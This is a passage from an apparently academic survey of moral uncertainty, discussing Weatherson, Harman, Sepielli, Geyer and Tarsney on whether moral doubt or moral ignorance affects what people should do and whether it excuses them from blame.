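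Sepielli also has a positive argument for taking moral doubt into account, which is that it can give people a reason to think harder. Weatherson agrees that moral reflection is valuable, and describes it as putting our values in order. But his view seems to imply that only people who are mistaken have a reason to reconsider. Sepielli compares moral reflection to research into the health effects of DHA, a fatty acid. All the researchers have a reason to continue, even those whose current opinion is correct, because nobody has settled the question. The same seems true of people thinking about the ethics of war.

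### The dean and his ethics committee

Dan Moller thinks moral risk should carry some weight. He describes a case that seems to show that ignoring it is wrong. Frank, the dean of a medical school, must choose between two research plans. Plan A involves slightly less paperwork. All ten members of his ethics committee are sure that plan B is permissible, but four of them think plan A would be a moral catastrophe. Frank has no time to look into it himself, and chooses plan A.

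Weatherson agrees that this looks bad, but he doesn't think moral risk is the reason. A dean shouldn't ignore his committee. The four members may also know something about the effects of plan A that Frank doesn't, in which case he is taking an ordinary factual risk. If he knows how the plan will affect people and still chooses it for convenience, that suggests poor character.

To isolate the moral risk, Weatherson imagines that Frank and the committee agree about all the facts. They also agree that plan A passes every plausible moral test except Kant's categorical imperative, and the four who object are committed Kantians. Weatherson thinks Frank should ignore the objectors, because a good person wouldn't change course over the latest journal articles about Kant. This is fairly persuasive, but a real dean would seldom know that a warning was purely theoretical, and if he didn't know, even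 Weatherson would want him to choose plan B.

### The regress

Defenders of MEC often complain that "do the right thing" is useless advice for someone who doesn't know what the right thing is. Weatherson replies that every theory eventually has this problem. In his example, option A is right, but the agent thinks it is horrible. She divides her credence among three theories, which assign the following values to her other options. An option is permissible on a theory if its value there is zero or more.

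| | X (credence 0.5) | Y (credence 0.1) | Z (credence 0.4) | Chance of being permissible | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0 | 0 | −20 | 0.6 | −8 |
| C | 0 | −30 | −10 | 0.5 | −7 |
| D | −1 | −5 | 0 | 0.4 | −1 |

(Weatherson prints −2 as the expected value of D, but his figures give −1, and the ranking is the same.)

Lockhart advises her to choose the option most likely to be permissible, which is B. Sepielli advises her to maximize expected value, which means choosing D. She doesn't know which of them to believe, so she decides to avoid whatever either of them ranks last. That rules out D and B, and she chooses C. But she could doubt this rule as well. Weatherson concludes that every theorist must at some point hold people to a standard they might sincerely reject. He thinks a standard about what is really valuable would be better than a technical rule about uncertainty.

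Sepielli has argued elsewhere that people may act on a rule as long as they aren't consciously unsure of it, even if they wouldn't bet their lives on it. Tarsney finds this too lenient, since failing to feel a doubt doesn't make it reasonable to ignore it. He accepts that at least one standard must apply to people whatever they believe, but thinks this standard is the enkratic principle, which says roughly that people should do what they believe they have most reason to do. Following this principle is part of being rational, whereas maximizing pleasure, for instance, is not. So even if Weatherson is right that some standard applies whatever people believe, their moral beliefs may still be relevant.

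Tarsney still has to say how the principle applies to someone who is unsure. If it requires her to maximize expected choiceworthiness, she should choose D, but he doubts that rationality demands such a specific attitude to risk. He also considers a weaker version based on stochastic dominance, which rules out an option only if some alternative is at least as likely to reach each level of value and more likely to reach at least one. None of B, C and D dominates another. B has the best chance of reaching 0, for example, but D has the best chance of reaching −1. The weaker version would stop the regress, but it wouldn't help her choose among the three.

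### The 2019 book and the symmetry argument

Weatherson (2019), in *Normative Externalism*, extends the view to beliefs as well as acts. He also answers what he considers the best argument for normative internalism, which is that moral and factual uncertainty should be treated alike. Russell (2020), in a review of the book, describes one of Weatherson's cases. A woman who doesn't know whether abortion is comparable to murder can help a friend obtain one, report the friend to the authorities or do nothing. Helping might make her an accomplice to murder, and reporting might be a terrible betrayal. Doing nothing avoids both dangers, as the safe drug does for Jackson's doctor. But Weatherson thinks she should either help or report her friend, depending on which is in fact right.

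Field uses a similar case in *Recklessness and Uncertainty* to argue that moral and factual doubt are equally relevant. Tanishka's patient wants her to amputate a healthy leg that feels as if it isn't his. She doesn't know whether his autonomy matters more than avoiding harm. She could amputate, or keep him under surveillance so that he doesn't try to do it himself, but either could be a serious wrong. A third option, psychiatric treatment, would probably relieve some of his symptoms. Field thinks Tanishka should choose the treatment, and it is hard to disagree.

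Field also has a simpler explanation of why Martha may eat the steak, which is that little is at stake. In Field's example, Martha is 90% sure that eating meat is permissible. The steak gives her 20 units of pleasure and the tofu gives her 5, while eating the steak has a moral value of −10 if it is wrong. If we put pleasure and moral value on the same scale, the 10% chance of wrongdoing lowers the steak's expected value by 1 unit, while the steak gives her 15 more units of pleasure than the tofu, so even MEC would allow it. People take small factual risks for pleasure too, such as driving to a gallery when there is a slight chance of hitting someone. Field finds it much less clear that Martha would be blameless if she were choosing whether to eat meat for the rest of her life. This doesn't prove Weatherson wrong about Martha, but it means her case gives his view little support.

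The book also criticizes a milder internalism, on which people should follow the principles they have good reason to accept. This view can excuse fanatics if "good reason" means that the principles seem reasonable to them, but it too sets an external standard if the phrase means that their evidence supports the principles. Russell thinks a middle way is to ask whether people did the best they could with the evidence they had or should have had. Robespierre, who sent people to the guillotine on flimsy pretexts, would fail this test despite his sincerity.

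### Huckleberry Finn and hypocrisy

In Mark Twain's novel, Huck believes that he ought to turn in his friend Jim, who has escaped from slavery, but he can't bring himself to do it. Most readers admire him for this. The example helps Weatherson because Huck responds to what really matters, against his own moral beliefs.

Tarsney changes the story so that Huck's mistake is about facts. Huck is now a utilitarian, and everyone he trusts has told him that slavery makes people happier overall. He still helps Jim, and we admire him just as much. But nobody would conclude from this that factual beliefs have no bearing on what people should do, so the original story can't show that moral beliefs have none. Field imagines a cousin, Tuck, who helps someone escape only to spite the slaveholder and deserves no praise. Weatherson could agree, since Tuck doesn't care about the person he is helping.

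In 2014, Weatherson still saw something wrong with people who act against their own principles for trivial reasons. His example was someone who eats meat despite being almost sure, mistakenly, that it is wrong. Weatherson called this person a hypocrite and thought that giving up on morality for a tastier lunch showed bad character. He allowed that Huck could be called a hypocrite too, but thought this revealed no flaw in Huck's character, because Huck acted for Jim's freedom. He denied that Martha was a hypocrite, since she only had some credence that she was doing wrong.

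By 2019 Weatherson no longer considered hypocrisy a vice. He wrote that people should live up to good principles "because they are good, not because they are one's own" (quoted in Field 2020). According to Russell, Weatherson points out that we would have preferred Robespierre to be more of a hypocrite. Russell suggests that hypocrisy may be a vice only when the principles are good, just as a promise may create a duty only when the promised act isn't terrible. We could then criticize someone who betrays good principles for a tastier lunch without wishing that Robespierre had been more faithful to his own.

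## Harman: moral uncertainty does not change what you should do

Few people would excuse Robespierre because he was sincere. Harman bases her case against uncertaintism on judgements like that one. Her main argument has two premises:

1. If uncertaintism is true, being certain of a false moral view exculpates, meaning that it frees a person from blame for the wrong acts it requires.
2. Being certain of a false moral view does not exculpate.

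If both are true, uncertaintism is false.

A theory of moral uncertainty can be tested on people who have no doubts, because certainty is the case where one view has a credence of 1. If moral credences determine what a person should do, someone who puts all her credence in one view should do what it requires, and MEC, MFT and MFO all have this result. Geyer (2018), in *Moral Uncertainty and Moral Culpability*, rejects the argument but shows that it doesn't depend on certainty. If someone divides her credence among several false theories that all rank the same wrongful act above every alternative, any rule that relies on her credences will favour that act, whatever the exchange rates between the theories.

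### From "should" to blame

The first premise relies on Harman's claim that a person is blameworthy for an act only if she subjectively should not have done it. Anne isn't to blame for poisoning her husband because, given what she believed, she should have handed him the drink. If she never looked at the bottle, she may be to blame for carelessness, but not for the poisoning itself. Suppose uncertaintism is true and a fanatic is certain his cause requires him to kill. Then he subjectively should kill, so he isn't to blame for killing.

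Harman takes the uncertaintist's "should" to be moral. Her example is Bill, who has the same credences as B but doesn't care about morality. The argument for caution seems to apply equally to Bill, so its "should" can't merely be advice about how to achieve his goals.

### Why factual mistakes excuse

The second premise is more controversial. Harman supports it with the case of Max, who works for a Mafia family. Max is deeply convinced that loyalty requires him to kill innocent people when the family's finances depend on it, and he would be ashamed to refuse. Harman thinks he is plainly to blame for the killings.

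Harman's *Does Moral Ignorance Exculpate?* (2011) gives a more ordinary example, adapted from Gideon Rosen. An American father in the 1950s saves to send his sons to college but not his daughter. He cares about being moral and has thought about morality a reasonable amount, and he takes it for granted that this is permissible. He has no false beliefs about what he is doing. Most of us would still blame him.

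Rosen thinks we are often wrong to blame such people. He thinks someone who does wrong out of ignorance is to blame only if she is to blame for the ignorance, which requires her to have broken some earlier duty, such as a duty to ask questions or to stop and think. If she didn't realize she was breaking that duty, the same condition applies to this earlier ignorance. So she is to blame only if at some point she knowingly acted against her own better judgement, and the father may never have done that.

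Harman first points out that mere ignorance doesn't excuse even factual mistakes. If someone thinks a spoonful of powder is equally likely to be sugar or cyanide and stirs it into another person's coffee, she doesn't know that she is poisoning anyone, but she is still to blame. At best, then, it is false belief that excuses. Anne did have a false belief, but two different principles could explain why it excuses her:

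- A person is blameworthy for an act only if she believed it had the features that in fact make it wrong.
- A person is blameworthy for an act only if she believed it had those features and also believed that they made it wrong.

Anne is blameless under both principles because she had no idea that the drink was poison, but Max, who knows he is killing innocent people, is blameless only under the second. Since the first principle is weaker and fully explains why Anne is blameless, her case gives us no reason to accept the second.

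This is a good reply to anyone who argues from factual mistakes to moral ones, but it leaves open whether moral mistakes excuse. In *Ethics is Hard! What Follows?*, Harman (2019) accepts that we have to settle that question by looking directly at people like Max.

Someone could blame Max without accepting Harman's premise by saying that he must have been lazy or careless in his moral thinking. Harman has two replies. First, this would blame him only for how he formed his beliefs and for the deaths that resulted, but he is also to blame for knowingly killing people. Second, careful people can also end up with terrible moral views. Max may have listened to his critics and concluded that they have fallen for a "wimpy" morality that neglects one's own family. Ethics is hard, and many people who think seriously about it still go badly wrong, so excusing them would mean excusing much of what we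 now condemn.

Harman rejects the natural view that people who know they are doing wrong are worse than people who don't. She compares two men who work to stop same-sex couples from marrying. Kurt believes that such marriages are wrong, while Louis thinks they should be legal but works for the campaign because it pays well. Mark, who wants to marry his partner, can resent both men for working to deny him a right. He can also resent Kurt for thinking that Mark's relationship is worth less than other people's, so Harman concludes that Kurt is more blameworthy. But Mark also has a complaint that applies only to Louis, who knew that Mark was entitled to marry and worked against him for money. It isn't obvious which complaint is more serious.

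### Blame as a failure to care

Harman explains these judgements with an account of blame from the philosopher Nomy Arpaly. On this account, people are blameworthy for a wrong act if they do it because they don't care enough, de re, about what matters morally. Anne may have cared about her husband as much as anyone could. Max knows that the shopkeeper is innocent, but this doesn't move him enough to stop. The father knows that his daughter will have fewer opportunities than her brothers, but this doesn't move him enough either.

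The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* describes this as one side of a wider dispute. Some philosophers think a person can be blamed for a wrong act only if she is aware that it is wrong. Harman and Weatherson think she need only be aware of the features that make it wrong.

Harman concedes that it would be odd to blame Max for acting on his moral beliefs but not for holding them, so she blames him for both. One way of caring about innocent people is to believe that killing them is wrong because they are innocent, and Max doesn't believe this. In her 2011 paper she proposes that people have a moral duty to believe the moral truths that bear on what they do, and that they can fail in this duty even after thinking carefully. Huckleberry Finn would then deserve praise for protecting Jim and blame for believing that he ought to turn him in.

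This is a demanding view, because people don't choose the moral community they grow up in. Harman accepts that blame can depend on luck. She thinks a drunk driver who hits a child is more blameworthy than an equally drunk driver who gets home without meeting anyone. Max is a bad person even though he became one through bad luck. Anyone who thinks luck can't affect what people deserve in this way has a reason to reject her second premise.

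### How Actualism sorts the cases

Harman's alternative is Actualism, under which moral beliefs matter only as evidence about the non-moral facts. Bob's 10% credence in the speaker's view therefore doesn't affect what he should do. He should teach Sue to drive because he knows that refusing would mean breaking a promise to her just because she is a woman. Harman adds that Sue could reasonably resent him for refusing, even if she knew he was only trying to avoid a moral risk.

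Betsy's case shows how a moral belief can matter as evidence. She is wondering whether to press a red button and doesn't know what it does. An adviser tells her only that pressing it is 90% likely to be required, though not very important, and 10% likely to be gravely wrong. Betsy has sound moral views and knows the adviser shares them. She should therefore have about 10% credence that pressing the button would mean something like killing or seriously injuring an innocent person, and 90% credence that it would mean something like keeping a minor promise. That puts her in Barbara's position, so she shouldn't press it.

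Ben hears the same words from his adviser, but he knows more about the button. It will send the governor either a bill to help hurricane victims or a bill to allow same-sex marriage. Ben and his adviser both think the first bill is good and the second is gravely wrong. Ben works out from the adviser's figures that the button has a 90% chance of sending the hurricane bill and a 10% chance of sending the marriage bill. Uncertaintism implies that he shouldn't press it. Harman thinks both bills are in fact good, so under Actualism Ben should press it.

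She also discusses an apparent counterexample. An oracle tells Arthur that he is morally required to push a green button. Arthur has many bad moral views, so he infers that the button does one of several things he approves of that are in fact wrong. Actualism implies that he shouldn't push it, even though the oracle is right. Harman accepts this, and suggests it will seem less strange if Arthur is also to blame for his moral beliefs. It still seems strange that someone could hear the moral truth from an oracle, believe it, and be wrong to act on it.

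Field's example of a doctor, Tanishka, poses a different problem. Tanishka chooses a moderately good treatment because she can't tell which of two others would be seriously wrong. If one of those others is in fact required, Actualism implies that she shouldn't have chosen the moderate treatment, because her only reason for choosing it is moral doubt. Harman needn't blame her, since she cares about both her patient's autonomy and his health. But her choice will seem right to many readers, not just forgivable.

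### False or uninteresting?

Uncertaintists could reply that they and Harman are answering different questions. Perhaps Bob should teach Sue if we ignore his moral beliefs, but shouldn't if we take all his beliefs into account. Harman insists that Actualism is also about what people should do in light of everything they believe, and defends this with an analogy. Mary wrongly believes that a certain way of reasoning is good. It would lead her to believe a claim, P, that her evidence doesn't support. Mary shouldn't believe P, even when we take into account her trust in that way of reasoning. Harman argues that, in the same way, Bob's beliefs about how he should act don't determine how he should act.

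Harman discusses a complication for the analogy. George has reasoned well to a conclusion, but someone he respects tells him that this kind of reasoning is unreliable, and George has a 10% credence that this is right. It seems he should become a little less confident in his conclusion. Harman finds this plausible and replies that morality may differ from epistemology, the theory of knowledge and belief. That is fair, but it limits how much Mary's case supports actualism. Mary's case shows that a person's opinions about how to reason don't settle what she should believe. Actualism is the stronger claim that moral doubts don't by themselves affect what a person should do.

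Uncertaintists might fall back on a "should" that depends only on a person's moral beliefs. Harman allows that claims about this "should" can be true, but thinks they are uninteresting. Suppose Nora knows that scientists agree the earth is more than 6,000 years old, and that Tom says it isn't. If she were to go only by what Tom says, she should believe him, but nobody has any reason to care what she should believe on that basis. Harman concludes that uncertaintism is false if its "should" depends on everything a person believes, and uninteresting if it depends only on her moral beliefs.

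Sepielli (2017), in *How Moral Uncertaintism Can Be Both True and Interesting*, agrees about Nora but not about the moral case. Considering only Tom's opinion is like deciding whether to get a tattoo by considering only the reasons in favour. The probabilities of moral views aren't an arbitrary selection like this, because they determine what would count as a person's best try at doing what she has reason to do. Someone who is unsure which moral view is true can't use Actualism to find her best try, since she would first have to know which view is true. (She could be unsure about her best try as well, which invites Weatherson's regress, but Sepielli expects that different rules for handling doubt will often favour the same act.)

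Sepielli then divides subjective rightness into two orders. First-order rightness depends on the true moral theory and the probabilities of the non-moral facts, as in Actualism. Second-order rightness depends on the probabilities of moral theories. When the two conflict, no further fact settles what is right overall. Sepielli thinks this never leaves a person torn, because someone who is sure of a moral theory will think the same act is right in both orders, and someone who isn't sure can be guided only by the second.

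This explains why it seems irrational to decide that an act is right and then not do it, which Harman has trouble explaining. But Harman wanted to know what a person should do given everything she believes, and Sepielli gives up a lot by answering that there is no such thing. On this view, MEC could at most be the correct rule for second-order rightness, and it couldn't override Actualism.

### Whose probabilities?

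In a separate reply to the argument about blame, Sepielli denies that the relevant probabilities are the agent's own credences. He instead uses the "epistemic probability" of a moral claim, the kind people express when they say there is a slight chance of rain. Someone who says this is talking about the weather, not reporting her state of mind, and she could be wrong. Bob has a 10% credence that women shouldn't drive, but Sepielli puts the epistemic probability at about zero. On this version of uncertaintism, Bob should teach Sue, and his false view needn't excuse him if he refuses, so Harman's first premise fails.

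But Bob has to estimate these probabilities himself. He thinks there is a 10% chance that the speaker is right, so if he sincerely tries to follow the rule, he will refuse to teach Sue. The reply gives observers the right verdict about Bob, but it doesn't guide Bob any better than his credences did. Guidance was supposed to be the advantage over Actualism.

Sepielli also suggests that moral beliefs may excuse people when those beliefs are close to the epistemic probabilities. Someone who accepts a complicated theory that values pleasure and autonomy but contains a subtle inconsistency makes a mistake of cleverness, while Bob's mistake is one of character. That seems right, so some false moral views might excuse the people who hold them even if Max's doesn't.

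### A rational "should"

Geyer also argues that the first premise is true only of a few forms of internalism that nobody defends. The better forms concern what it is rational for a person to do, not what she morally should do. A bank robber can plan a robbery rationally and still be to blame for it. Similarly, it might be rational for Max to act on his moral beliefs without excusing him at all.

This reply works, but if MEC is a rule of rationality, its defenders can't say that Bernard would be morally wrong to ignore his 10% credence, only that he would be irrational. MacAskill and colleagues call it "morally reckless" to ignore the stakes, and they would need to explain why that is a moral criticism. The reply also makes it less clear what MEC implies for Bill, who doesn't care about morality. This is less of a problem for some uncertaintists because, as Harman acknowledges, neither Sepielli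 nor Jacob Ross based the case for the view on blame.

### Can a justified moral mistake excuse?

Uncertaintists who keep the moral "should" can instead reject the second premise. Most plausibly, they can say that a false moral belief excuses someone if it is epistemically justified, meaning that the person's evidence supports it. This fits a version of uncertaintism on which people should be guided by the moral credences they have good reason to hold, whatever they actually believe.

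Harman revises her argument to meet this proposal. If the proposal is true, then being justifiably certain of a false moral view frees someone from blame for acting on it, which Harman denies. Defenders of the proposal presumably think that people can get justified moral beliefs by trusting others. If so, Max could have learned his morality from people he had every reason to trust. He would still know that he was killing innocent people, and Harman thinks he would still be to blame.

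Harman thinks it is sometimes appropriate to blame someone for a justified belief, though this may seem unfair. A woman with just enough evidence to justify believing that her brother committed a serious crime may still owe it to him not to believe it yet. Harman also doubts that people like Max are ever justified, because ordinary life gives everyone a great deal of evidence about what matters morally. Finally, she finds the proposal poorly motivated, because an honest factual mistake can excuse someone even if her reasoning was bad. If moral mistakes excuse in the same way, it is unclear why they would have to be justified.

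Geyer suspects that readers blame Max because they assume his beliefs are unjustified, and finds it harder to blame him as his upbringing is described more fully. In Geyer's own example, Glinda acts on a justified but mistaken view about abortion, and Geyer thinks we wouldn't blame her. Harman accepts the opposite conclusion, writing that if abortion is wrong, doctors who perform abortions are blameworthy even if they believe it is permissible.

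Her second premise is hardest to believe here. Everyone who reads about Max already knows that he is wrong, but reasonable people disagree about abortion, and some of them must be acting on false views. Harman replies that no moral question is simply easy or hard, because what seems obvious to us was hard for our ancestors, and our descendants may find our hard questions obvious. That makes it difficult to excuse Glinda and condemn Max on the ground that her question was harder, but someone could accept this and become more forgiving of Max.

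Harman (2017), in *When Is Failure to Realize Something Exculpatory?*, raises a further puzzle for her own side. According to Abbate (2020), in *On Moral Ignorance and Mistakes of Fact*, Harman holds that moral ignorance is always blameworthy but that failing to realize something can excuse a person, even when she had enough evidence to realize it. Harman leaves the difference unexplained.

### What other people think

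The second premise depends heavily on how we judge people like Max, so it matters whether others judge them the same way. In a 2024 dissertation, Theisen reported that lay people did not treat moral ignorance as an excuse. *The exculpatory potential of moral ignorance* (2026) presents the research in more detail. The experiment used a "blame-updating" design, which lets participants revise their judgements of blame as they learn more about a case. It examined how hard the moral question was, whether the wrongdoer had met the procedural duties Rosen describes, and what moral evidence the wrongdoer had. Participants blamed wrongdoers less, for both their acts and their beliefs, when the moral question was hard, but not because ignorance served as an excuse. Meeting the procedural duties made no consistent difference.

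The result was different in a further analysis limited to participants who had passed checks on whether they had taken in the relevant details of the case. Moral ignorance had a moderate to large excusing effect when the wrongdoer had met the procedural duties but had been exposed to biased evidence. Only a third of participants passed both checks for this combination. The study's interpretation is that many people are reluctant to accept that a conscientious person could be unable to discover a moral truth.

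The main result supports Harman's claim that blaming people like Max is an ordinary reaction. But her premise concerns people who thought responsibly and still got it wrong, and most participants don't seem to have pictured the wrongdoer that way. The third of participants who did were more forgiving, which favours Geyer's explanation of why we blame Max. That analysis was exploratory, though, and people who readily believe that a moral truth can be out of reach may already be more forgiving. Even a clear majority wouldn't settle whether Max deserves blame, since most people in a society can be wrong about morality, as they once were about slavery.
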